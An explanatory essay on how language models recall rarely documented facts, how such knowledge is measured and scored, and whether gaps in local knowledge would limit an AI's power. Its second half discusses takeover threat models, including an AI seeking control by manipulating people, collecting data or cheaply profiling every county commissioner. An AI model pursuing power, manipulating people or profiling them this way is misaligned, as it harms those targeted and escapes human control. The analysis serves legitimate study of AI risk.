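# What language models know about rarely documented people and places, and what it implies for AI power

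## Rare facts, common facts and how a model's knowledge is tested

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a passage continues. Most of what it can answer about the world comes from that text, which covers the world unevenly. A current model will almost certainly give the right name if asked who the president of France is. If asked for the clerk of a small rural county, an official who in many US states keeps public records and helps run elections, the same model may name a former clerk, another county's clerk or an invented person, or it may answer "I don't know". Being able to search for information narrows this gap but doesn't close it. In *CIVI* (2026), a test of AI systems that search for civic information, average accuracy was 65.6% on questions about federal government and 56.7% on questions about local government.

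People who write about AI disagree on how much the gaps in models' knowledge of rarely documented people and places matter. Some think power depends on particular offices, sites and individuals, most of them rarely documented, so the gaps limit what an AI could do. Others think an AI could obtain such facts whenever it needed them. Both positions depend on what models know and how anyone can measure it.

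### How text becomes stored knowledge

A model consists largely of parameters, which are adjustable numbers, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. During pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the model predicts the next word or word-piece in a text, and the training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct one more probable. One page that says Dante was born in Florence changes the parameters only a little, but thousands of such pages, in different wordings, keep moving them in the same direction until the model completes the statement correctly and can usually answer a question about it. A model's stored knowledge, which researchers also call "parametric knowledge", is whatever it can answer from its parameters alone, without a search. Factual recall means producing a correct fact from that knowledge.

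A fact that appears twice in the training data adjusts the model in its favour only twice, with an enormous number of unrelated adjustments in between. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), calls this gradient dilution: the expected adjustment in a fact's favour is proportional to how often the fact appears, and later updates from common material can overwrite it. The survey adds that training also pushes models towards plausible errors, because when a model lacks a particular fact, a generic continuation still lowers its average prediction error. In the survey's example, a model may call a person from eighteenth-century France a peasant because most people there were.

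*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) tested how many times a model must see a fact to learn it. The researchers invented facts, so that no other text could have taught them, and inserted them at different rates into the training text of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these facts rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. Today's commercial models are far larger and may well need fewer exposures. Recall also depends on repetition in natural text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance of recalling it.

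### Zipf's law and the long tail

Mentions in text roughly follow a power law. In the version that bears the linguist George Zipf's name, the item of rank *r* gets

f(r) = f(1) / r^s

mentions, where f(1) is the count for the most-mentioned item and the exponent *s* is close to 1. Suppose the best-known official in a collection of text has a million mentions and *s* is exactly 1. The second has 500,000, the tenth 100,000 and the thousandth 1,000. The millionth has one. If *s* is 1.5 instead, the thousandth official gets about 32 mentions.

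With *s* at 1 and a million officials in all, the top thousand get about 52% of all mentions. The bottom half million get one or two mentions each, less than 5% of the total. They belong to the long tail, the very many facts, people and places that each appear only rarely in written sources. Most of what exists is in the long tail. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, put 99.7% of the entities in Wikipedia outside the most frequently mentioned group, and Wikipedia leaves out nearly everyone. In the example, only the first 3,300 or so officials reach the 300-exposure figure. Even that count is generous, because a mention of an official may not state the fact that somebody later asks about.

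*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also gives a theoretical result about the rarest facts. It concerns facts that follow from no pattern, such as birthdays. Einstein's birthday appears in many places, but another person's may appear only once, in an obituary. The singleton rate is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. If a model fresh from pretraining has probabilities that match the frequencies in its data, its error rate must be at least roughly the singleton rate, minus terms that shrink as the data grow and as the number of possible wrong answers rises. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound does not apply to a model that later training has taught to decline to answer, which is one reason scoring rules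 matter.

Low frequency has different causes, and Badhe and colleagues sort the long tail along four dimensions that often overlap:

- **Linguistic:** languages and dialects with little written text, which models also tend to break into many short fragments.
- **Cultural and geopolitical:** events, customs and people of regions with a small presence online.
- **Domain-specific:** rare diseases, local statutes, the procedures of lower courts, craft techniques.
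- **Temporal:** events after the end of the training data, and older history that the modern web seldom discusses.

The scheme has no category for local information, meaning facts about a place's offices, sites and residents that are useful mainly to people who deal with that place. English is the best-documented language and the United States is one of the best-documented countries, so a county clerk in Ohio falls into the tail only because the office is obscure and its holder changes. A clerk in rural Ethiopia falls into the tail for those two reasons and also because the language and the country are poorly documented.

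### Estimating how rare a fact is

The developers of most commercial models do not publish the training text, so researchers cannot know how often a given fact appeared in it. They use substitute measures instead.

The most direct measure of how common a fact is in training data is a count of relevant documents. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, searched several public training collections for documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. Counting mentions of just the subject or just the answer worked less well, and for pairs that appeared together fewer than five times, those counts did not track accuracy. The method is still rough. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27%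 held something relevant, and the rest were of no use. They also discarded every question with a count of zero, on the reasonable assumption that software had probably misidentified a name, but this excluded the very rarest facts.

Much of the difficulty in counting how often a text mentions an entity comes from names. "Buffalo" may be a city, a football team or an animal, and a document may refer to the city only as "his hometown". Gottesman and colleagues labelled the mentions in English Wikipedia by what they refer to and trained models on the result. Their labels stayed more than 97% correct as they collected more passages for each entity, while the accuracy of one method that matched names and nicknames fell to 27%. Counted with these labels, the number of passages that mention both a question's subject and its answer tracked correct answers more closely than page views did.

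Page views are nevertheless the most convenient substitute, since Wikipedia publishes them, and they work well enough for famous names but poorly for obscure ones. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compares page views with the probability that 22 models assign to each name and finds an average correlation of 0.70. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counts mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the training text of OLMo, a model family whose 7.4 trillion tokens (word-pieces) of training text are public. Page views correlated with mentions at 0.76 overall, but among the 200 least-mentioned entities of each type the average fell to 0.10, and for people and places it was practically zero. Some of that drop is expected, because any correlation shrinks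 within a narrow range, but the average was still 0.41 among the most-mentioned entities, which also span a narrow range. A study that ranks obscure mayors by page views is therefore ordering them almost at random with respect to how often the training text mentions them.

Other substitutes measure how thoroughly people have documented an entity. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines page views with links, database identifiers, page length and the number of recorded statements. *Beyond Questions* (2026) counts statements in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. *TailNLG* (2026) uses that count and also checks whether an entity has a page in only one of three languages. Academic citations provide a similar measure for scholars. These all measure the attention of editors and authors, and none can rank a person who has no entry.

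None of these measures shows how much a fact matters to the people affected. US counties help to run elections, public health and emergency management, but Route Fifty's *When AI explains local government, authority gets blurred* (2026) describes AI answers that default to state agencies even where the county holds the authority and has published the fact. A resident trying to vote needs the county office. Badhe and colleagues object to frequency as a definition for the same reason, since a fact that is rare on the general web may be basic to contract law or materials science.

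### Three kinds of test

The simplest test uses short questions and allows no search, so the model has to answer from stored knowledge. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Each question had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. Two people working independently had to agree on the answer, and at least two websites had to support it. These rules make grading reliable but exclude much local information. The answer to "who is the county clerk?", for example, changes with elections and may appear on only one web page. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

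*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a newer test of the same kind, with 6,000 questions on law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. The best accuracy in November 2025 was 39%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 79%, after the testers removed questions that had become too easy. Models' stored knowledge of specialist material has plainly grown fast. But the questions come from authoritative academic and industry publications, so the score is evidence of what models know about well-published subjects and only weak evidence of what they know about small places.

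In a test with retrieval, a system fetches documents when a question is asked and gives them to the model. A right answer then depends on whether the system fetched a suitable document and whether the model read it correctly. Badhe and colleagues warn that retrieval systems, too, may favour well-known material.

Browsing tasks go further by requiring a browsing agent, a model that runs its own searches and opens pages over many steps, to find the evidence itself. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean example, uses questions that are hard to answer through direct search but easy to check, each with one short, stable answer on the public web. Success shows that the agent can find obscure information, but it is little evidence of what the model has stored. The design also guarantees that the answer is online, and nobody can guarantee that for questions about a small county.

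### What a guess is worth

Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Whether it helps a model's score depends on the scoring rule. For example, two models might both know the answers to the same four questions out of ten. Model A answers those four and abstains on the other six. Model B answers the four and guesses on the other six, getting one right and five wrong.

| | Model A (abstains) | Model B (guesses) |
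|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong / unanswered | 4 / 0 / 6 | 5 / 5 / 0 |
| Accuracy (correct out of all ten) | 40% | 50% |
| Precision (correct out of answers given) | 100% | 50% |
| F-score | 57% | 50% |
| Points if a wrong answer costs 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Points if a wrong answer costs 9 | 4 | −40 |

B scores higher on accuracy, the most common measure, although half of its answers are false. SimpleQA reports the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision, which puts A ahead. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can still reward guessing. One more guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score, so A would gain by guessing whenever it was 29% sure of an answer.

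Tests can discourage guessing by penalizing wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, with one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining and a loss of t/(1−t) for an error. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of p − (1−p)·t/(1−t), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. They argue that models guess partly because most tests don't penalize errors, so developers who train for high scores also train models to guess. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

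The choice of scoring rule changes how models rank. AA-Omniscience's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both reached 39% accuracy, but GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right and Grok 4 to 64%, so their net scores were about −10 and 0. Claude 4.1 Opus, with 36% accuracy, came first at 4.8 because it abstained more. Fable 5.2's current net score of 67 implies that roughly 12% of its answers are wrong.

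When a task has many targets, such as naming every member of a council, the counterpart of accuracy is the share found, meaning the fraction of all existing targets that a system identifies correctly. This share can change independently of precision. In *Beyond Questions*, GPT-5.4's share found was 39% for the most documented group of entities and 24% for the least documented, while its precision barely changed.

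### Four ways to get the clerk wrong

A model that gives the wrong name for the county clerk gets the same mark whatever caused the error, and the possible causes have little in common. The simplest is that the model never learned the fact because it appeared too rarely in the training text, or not at all.

A model may also have learned a fact but fail to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate this failure from never having stored the fact. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the original passage up to the point where the answer comes. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, two in each direction (for example, "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). GPT-5 and Gemini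 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet failed on 26–34% when they had to answer immediately, most often on rare facts. Models could often pick the right answer from a list when they could not produce it unaided, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) likewise finds that recognition and recall emerge at different points in training. A multiple-choice test can therefore make stored knowledge look more usable than it is. But all of Calderon and colleagues' facts came from Wikipedia. When a model cannot answer a question about a clerk who appears on one county web page, it is still more likely that the model never stored the fact.

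An out-of-date answer is a different fault. For example, a model may correctly recall who held an office when its training data ended, but someone else has since been elected. Tests that include only unchanging facts cannot detect this fault.

Finally, a model may state a fact that is true of somebody else with the same name. This mix-up is most likely for obscure people, because most of the text a model has seen under their name is about a better-documented namesake. A model can also blend names, and the resulting error can look much the same to a reader. When the Amarillo Pioneer, a Texas news site, asked a chatbot in 2023 for the candidates for mayor, one reply included "Jim Miller, a former city manager". The city manager at the time was Jared Miller, who was not on the list of candidates.

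The remedy depends on why the model got the fact wrong. More time to reason can help it recall a fact it has stored, a current document corrects an old one, and adding the county and the person's office to the question may help it distinguish two people with the same name. If the training text never contained the name, only a document helps, and only if somebody has published one.

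## The view that AI lacks the local knowledge power depends on

On one view, the gap in models' knowledge is a real limit on AI because much of what power depends on is unpublished. Suppose a company uses an AI system to try to get a data centre approved in a rural county. The system probably knows planning law, which is public. But the outcome may depend on which commissioner the others follow, or on whether the engineer at the electricity utility trusts the company. Few people know such things, and hardly anyone writes them down.

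At its strongest, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Getting and keeping power depends on particular officials, sites, suppliers and customs.
2. Few written sources describe most of these.
3. Language models are least reliable on subjects that few written sources describe.
4. Search draws on the same written sources, so it leaves much of the gap open.
5. Therefore, an AI's ability in mathematics or code overstates its ability to steer events.

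Each step has published defenders in some form, though most of them were writing about something else. The link between the steps is a reconstruction, since these defenders do not argue that AI will lack power because models recall rare facts badly.

### Scott and the harbour pilot

The best-known argument for the first premise predates language models. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott examined large state projects that went wrong, among them Soviet collective farms and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers. He argues that the planners ignored what he calls metis, a Greek word usually translated as "cunning". Scott uses it for the practical skill of responding to constantly changing surroundings, which people acquire through practice, usually in one place, and often can't explain.

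His clearest example is the harbour pilot. When a large ship approaches a major port, the captain typically hands control to a local pilot. The captain can navigate any ocean, but the pilot knows the harbour's shifting sandbars, unmarked reefs and local traffic. Much of that knowledge would be useless in another port, but captains and insurers agree that in this one it should override the general rules of navigation.

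Scott also argues that formal organisations depend on knowledge their rules leave out. In a work-to-rule strike, employees do exactly what the regulations require, and work slows drastically. During one such action at Caterpillar, the equipment manufacturer, workers went back to the engineers' official procedures because they knew this would slow production and lower quality.

In Scott's view, politics, diplomacy and war require a great deal of metis because an opponent, unlike the wind a sailor adjusts to, responds and tries to outwit the other side. He lists a revolutionary seizure of power among the tasks with too many interactions to calculate. He puts mathematics at the other extreme, since the Pythagorean theorem holds for right triangles everywhere. That contrast is the best support in his book for the fifth step, because it implies that a system could excel at mathematics but have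 little of the skill that politics requires. However, Scott allows that discovering a theorem, as opposed to proving it, may also take metis.

In most of Scott's examples the plans failed, but that doesn't mean the planners lost power. Forced collectivisation was inefficient and at times led to famine, but it also made the harvest easier for the state to see and take. Officials often kept the system going by tolerating private plots and other practices outside the plan. So Scott gives stronger evidence that states need local knowledge to govern *well* than that they need it to govern at all. He also thinks ignorance of local conditions produces a disaster only when combined with an ideology of large-scale planning, an authoritarian state and a civil society too weak to resist, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010).

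Someone with enough power can also change a place instead of learning about it. Scott describes chicken companies that supply farmers with chicks and dictate the building, the feed and the timetable. One specialist can then inspect a hundred farms with the same checklist while knowing very little about any of them. This kind of control works best for a company or government that already has money or authority, so it helps more with keeping power than with getting it. It can also be fragile. In the Andes, a standardised potato that needed a narrow range of conditions usually failed within three or four years.

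### Whose places get written down

Much of the research behind the second premise comes from geographers. In *The silicon gaze* (2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham trace the uneven record back to print. Universities, scientific societies and surveying offices in imperial capitals decided which places were worth describing, and large parts of Africa, Asia and Latin America stayed blank on authoritative maps. Digital sources inherited the pattern. Earlier research by Graham and colleagues found missing or uncertain statistics for sub-Saharan Africa, and very uneven coverage of places in Wikipedia even though anyone can edit it. *The silicon gaze* adds that training text is mostly prose, so a model may absorb little from spreadsheets or local records even where they exist.

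*The silicon gaze*, mainly an audit of how ChatGPT compares places, treats this as an injustice to the people left out, not as a limit on what an AI could do. Both can be true, since a government or company that knows little about a community may serve it badly and also find it hard to control.

Gaps between countries don't explain the data centre example. The United States is well documented, and the county may publish every land sale and every vote. The missing information is about who trusts whom. Some of it is missing because the people who have it can't easily state it. Scott retells a medical-school story about a doctor who was unusually good at spotting early syphilis but didn't know how he did it. Two colleagues watched him for weeks before they realised that he was reacting to a slight tremor in patients' eyes. Other doctors could then learn the sign, so this kind of knowledge can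 sometimes be written down, but identifying it took trained people on the spot.

Other information is missing or wrong because somebody benefits. *AI as Social Technology* (Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) describes Chinese provincial officials who manipulate the statistics their superiors use to judge them. Under Mao, inflated harvest figures led the central authorities to take the crops, and more than 30 million people starved. Farrell and Shalizi also cite the argument that authoritarian governments destroy the data they need to predict unrest by suppressing open dissent. In these cases, the record is worst where power is at stake, and an AI that trusted it would do worse than one with no record.

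### Rare cases and the limits of search

Farrell and Shalizi also come closest to stating the third premise as a general rule. They argue that developers train statistical models to perform well on average, which means accepting worse results in rare situations to get better results in common ones. Results are worse for small groups, for people whom the training text describes poorly and for anything really new. The model may give no sign that its output is unreliable in these cases. An official who meets a strange case can use it to rethink a policy, whereas an algorithm may apply the category it has already learned, with misplaced confidence.

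This explains why a model does worse on rare cases than on common ones, but not how badly it does on the rare ones. A larger model might improve on both. Power also depends on how much the model knows compared with human rivals, and a newly appointed governor or a foreign company may know as little about a county as the model does. Farrell and Shalizi mainly criticise the idea that AI could replace bureaucracy. Their "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies using AI will be less controllable than critics fear and enthusiasts hope.

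For the fourth premise, Kerche and colleagues draw on Zook and Graham's earlier work on search engines. Ranking software determines which information about a place people see, so search further filters a record that is already thin. Searches made from the same location but in different languages can give very different pictures of the place.

The premise is weaker for an AI that works inside an organisation. Farrell and Shalizi imagine paperwork in a Nebraska field office that becomes valuable when someone combines it with statistics from Florida and national data from Washington. They think language models could do much to combine such records once they are machine-readable. That would ease the problem, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that useful knowledge is scattered among many people. So the county's own AI system might have access to a good deal of information that the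 data centre company's system could never find on the web.

### From capability to power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a conclusion similar to the fifth step by a different argument. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* and its follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that AI has its effects when people deploy it, not when developers build it. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the long chain of causes between the two into four stages: new methods, products based on them, early adoption, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit. Passing the bar exam, for example, shows progress in methods, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

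Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think an AI could improve its own design and still face most of the obstacles to using its abilities. They mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. They also doubt that extra computing power helps everywhere as much as it does in chess. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Forecasting improves with better data, such as better polls, and they think relatively simple tools can extract nearly all the useful information from that data.

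Missing local facts are a small part of this argument. Narayanan comes closest to discussing them in the slides, where he says that learning from the internet is over and AI now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. The main obstacles are habits, laws and organisations, so an AI that knew every air traffic controller would still face the regulations and the budget. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore support the conclusion without needing premises two to four, and their argument would still hold if models knew rare facts perfectly. The argument is also partly a recommendation, since they say that many limits on AI's power are, "and should be", outside the system. They acknowledge that the whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

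Patel (2026) argues more simply in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and that skill at technical tasks is only loosely related to it. Physicists don't run the world, and Richard Trevithick died poor after inventing the high-pressure steam engine, although a country with many Trevithicks built an empire. But this argument is about a single brilliant system, because Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism. One reader replied that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and share memories. If so, it would get some cooperation without first earning the trust that people need.

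*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the ability to solve technical problems from what it calls strategic competence, which includes anticipating how opponents will respond and adapting when a plan fails. Anyone who describes an AI overcoming human resistance has to explain why it would have this competence. The paper also notes that an error can have enormous consequences with no strategy behind it, so even if a lack of local knowledge limits AI's power, that limit offers little reassurance about accidents.

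*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attributes the recent jump in AI's abilities to the absorption of ready-made human knowledge, which took billions of people millennia to produce, and expects diminishing returns now that models have absorbed most of it. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience has doubled since late 2025, which is evidence against that forecast, at least for well-published subjects. The argument is stronger for subjects on which no ready-made knowledge exists. A model won't learn which commissioner the others follow from more training on the same text, unless it can work out the answer from something in the text.

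### Facts and know-how

Scott's own account of metis raises a difficulty for the reconstructed step from poor recall to limited power. Recall tests measure knowledge of facts, but metis is mostly skill. Scott insists that it is more than a set of local values to plug into a general formula. He compares general rules to grammar and metis to speech, since someone can know every rule of a language and be unable to hold a conversation. By the same reasoning, a model could name every official in the county and handle them badly, or know none of the names and learn quickly once it started dealing with them. A low recall score is still some evidence about a model's political ability, because if no text names a county's clerk, probably no text describes its politics either. But the evidence is indirect, and the score doesn't measure that ability.

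Small gaps could still matter a great deal if errors compound. If a plan depends on ten local facts and the AI has a 60% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, its chance of getting all ten right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. At 95% per fact, it is about 60%. This is the best quantitative argument for the limiting view, but it assumes that one mistake ruins the plan and that nobody can correct mistakes along the way.

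Many plans leave more room for error. Scott quotes a description of erosion control in Japan in which an engineer builds a small dam, waits to see how the valley changes and only then decides on the next one. The engineer doesn't need complete knowledge at the start. Scott adds that only an experienced person can interpret the changes. A mistake in politics may also alert opponents, which a badly placed dam does not. Whether an AI could work like this depends on how many mistakes it could make and still succeed.

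The argument also needs a premise that the list leaves out. Premise four covers search, but people also obtain facts by measuring, inferring and asking. The conclusion follows in full only if those methods also fail or take too long.

### A strong version and a modest one

In its strong version, the view is that an AI, however capable, could not take or keep control of a country against opposition because it could not get the local knowledge it needed. For this to be true, the knowledge must be essential, and the AI must have no way to get it, even with a local person's help. The AI must also be unable to reshape the place, as the chicken companies do, until general rules are enough. None of the writers who supply the premises defends a claim this strong. Scott's own example counts against it, since captains who know nothing about a harbour's sandbars bring their ships in safely by taking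 a pilot aboard.

In the modest version of this view, the gap slows an AI down, causes more errors and makes it rely on local people. A ship that needs a harbour pilot, for example, gets in only with the help of someone who could have refused. Scott notes that guilds, crafts and whole communities often guard their knowledge as a monopoly, and such knowledge can be expensive. Before the Gulf War of 1990, Red Adair's team was the only one with much experience of putting out oil-well fires, so Adair could set his own price.

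In the data centre example, the AI system would have to find somebody who knows the commissioners. That person might mislead it, warn the commissioners, or take a consultant's fee and help. The modest version is compatible with any of these outcomes, so it leaves open whether the delay would be a few days or many years.

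## The view that an AI can learn or look up what it needs

How long the delay would last depends on how an AI could make up for what it doesn't know. Suppose the data centre company sent a human lobbyist to the county instead. The lobbyist might not know the commissioners' names on the first day either, but within a couple of weeks would have read the minutes, counted the votes and met a few well-connected people. Nobody would judge what the lobbyist can get done by what they knew on the first day.

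People who think the gap in knowledge hardly matters expect a capable AI to learn or look up what it needs, much as a person would, but faster. Some add that the gap is shrinking anyway, because larger models store rarer facts.

### Larger models and rarer facts

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, describes frontier models, the most capable of their time, as "compressed images of the expert discourse of their era". Experts publish papers, code and talks, and each round of training puts more of this work into a model's parameters. Li's usual example is a question about Hackergame, a yearly hacking contest run by a Linux user group at Li's university. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o knew the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones from 2023, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from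 consecutive years.

A larger model has room for more obscure facts, and Li finds that recall rises with the logarithm of a model's size. Li also argues that better training methods fit reasoning into ever smaller models, but that a fact that can't be inferred from anything else has to take up space in the parameters. Someone guessing when a university opened might narrow it to the last 500 years or so, but picking the right year still takes about 9 bits of information, since 2⁹ is 512.

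Estimates of a language model's storage capacity range from 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 2 trillion bits. If a simple fact about a person takes 50 bits (an assumed figure), the model could store five facts about each of the world's eight billion people, and nothing else. The names of the clerks of the roughly 3,000 US counties would take up a negligible part of that capacity. So when a very large model can't name a clerk, a lack of text about the clerk is a more likely reason than a lack of capacity. Li's experts have strong reasons to publish, but a commissioner has good reasons not to write down whose lead the others follow.

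### Reasoning without the facts

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks it doesn't matter whether a model has stored a particular fact. BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025) quotes him describing an ideal system as a tiny model with superhuman reasoning, access to every tool, and room to read a trillion tokens at once. He called using models as databases "sort of ridiculous" because they are slow, expensive and unreliable when used that way.

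Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, goes further. In an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he said that pretraining does two separate things, filling a model with knowledge and making it intelligent. "You don't need or want the knowledge," he said, because models probably rely on it too much when given something new. He would prefer a "cognitive core", perhaps with only a billion parameters, that keeps the methods of thinking and looks up the rest.

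This design relies on the difference between what a model stored in training and what it is currently reading. Karpathy compares the first to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago and the second to working memory. Patel's rough measure of the difference is that one version of Meta's Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of parameters per token of training text but uses about 320 kilobytes of memory per token it is reading, some 35 million times as much. This ratio probably exaggerates the difference, because memory used is not the same as information retained. Still, it helps explain why a model may need hundreds of repetitions to learn a rare fact in training, yet can use the same fact after one mention in a document it is reading.

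The core would also have to detect gaps in its knowledge. If a model confidently names last year's clerk as the current one, nothing prompts it to run a search, and Kalai and colleagues' account of why models guess suggests this won't be rare. Karpathy concedes that a model needs some basic knowledge, since it can't think properly if it has to look everything up. For example, an agent with no knowledge of planning commissions wouldn't search for their minutes.

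### Inferring, measuring and asking

Search finds only what somebody has recorded, but a newcomer can also work things out. The best-known argument for how far this could go is Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. An Earth where people as intelligent as Einstein are common receives about four million bits in six weeks and studies them for ten years before the next message comes. After a few more messages, people have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe. Eventually they infer the senders' psychology and outwit them, and the senders suspect nothing because they think far more slowly.

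Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using evidence efficiently. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence that reasoned ideally would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. But he accepts that one more bit of evidence can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and that evidence uncorrelated with a question can't help answer it.

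Those limits apply to the county too. If each of five commissioners is equally likely to be the one the others follow, identifying that person takes only log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information. A few years of recorded votes might supply that much if the others tend to change their positions after the leader speaks. But if the commissioners settle everything in private and then vote unanimously, the votes contain almost no information about who leads, and no AI, however intelligent, could identify the leader from them. The apple is an unusually favourable example because gravity works the same way everywhere, but it contains no information about a county clerk's name.

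When there is too little evidence, an agent can collect more. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI will turn into data much of the local knowledge that Hayek thought nobody could centralise. Shops now record every sale, and software can learn workers' habits from transcripts or eye movements. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig trace the pattern back to Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s used a central computer to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. A co-founder said the managers' job was to carry out the plan, "not to plan".

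Their model compares local managers who own their outlets with a headquarters that owns all of them. If only the managers can hold the local knowledge, local ownership always produces more value. Once the knowledge can move, central ownership is better whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

Here N is the number of outlets and K is the number headquarters can track. λ is the factor by which coordination raises the return on extra effort, and α is the share of that return a manager could get alone. With 100 outlets and α at 0.2, a headquarters that can track 25 of them needs coordination to multiply the return by about 4.8. If AI lets it track all 100, a factor of 1.2 is enough. The paper adds that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power.

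In the model, though, the knowledge has already become transferable, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that AI may fail on rare cases with little data. They expect that weakness to shrink, partly because they assume AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. A franchise owner also has the right to install tills and cameras in every store, while the data centre company has no right to monitor the commissioners in this way. It could submit a small, harmless zoning request and watch how each commissioner reacts, but that would give it only one observation, and the commissioners would know who had made the request.

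The remaining way for an AI to learn what it needs is to get people to tell it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter most to an AI seeking control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. All six are skills rather than factual knowledge. Bostrom warns against imagining a superintelligence as a clever nerd with no feel for people, because even an AI that began with only technical ability could, if it were good enough at improving itself, develop the social, political and strategic skills it lacked.

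However, *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a reading-group guide to that chapter, explains that Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that good at manipulation could presumably get a commissioner's friend to talk. The argument doesn't cover weaker systems, which will come first. The guide also quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's advantage over people to a human's over a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's, since elephants have much larger brains than mice but don't run the world.

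### When an investigation costs three dollars

People rarely investigate a county commissioner because it's rarely worth the time. An investigation is generally worthwhile when its chance of success multiplied by the value of the answer exceeds its cost. At even odds, a $1,000 investigation makes sense only if the answer is worth more than $2,000. A $3 investigation makes sense if the answer is worth more than $6, and an answer about nearly anyone is worth that much to somebody.

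Costs have already fallen that far for some tasks. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) reports that an AI system can profile one person for under $3, while a human expert takes 18 minutes. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) gives a cost of $1 to $4 for each attempt to identify the person behind an anonymous profile. At $60 an hour, the expert's 18 minutes would cost $18, so the saving is modest for one target but large for many. If 3,000 counties have five commissioners each, profiling all 15,000 would take one expert 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. An AI system could do it for under $45,000, and many copies could work at once.

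In Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026), Altman describes the same effect in software, using the example of a computer game that only a few thousand people would enjoy. Such a game never made economic sense before, but now it does. By the same logic, it could make economic sense for an AI to learn about people and places that interest almost nobody.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, applied the point to whole populations in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which explained why the company opposes using its models for mass domestic surveillance. In a passage quoted by The Spokesman-Review, a US newspaper, he warned that powerful AI can turn "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and on a massive scale. The US government can already buy location and purchase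 histories from commercial data brokers, according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). One person interviewed there said that the limit on surveillance used to be collecting data and is now analysing it.

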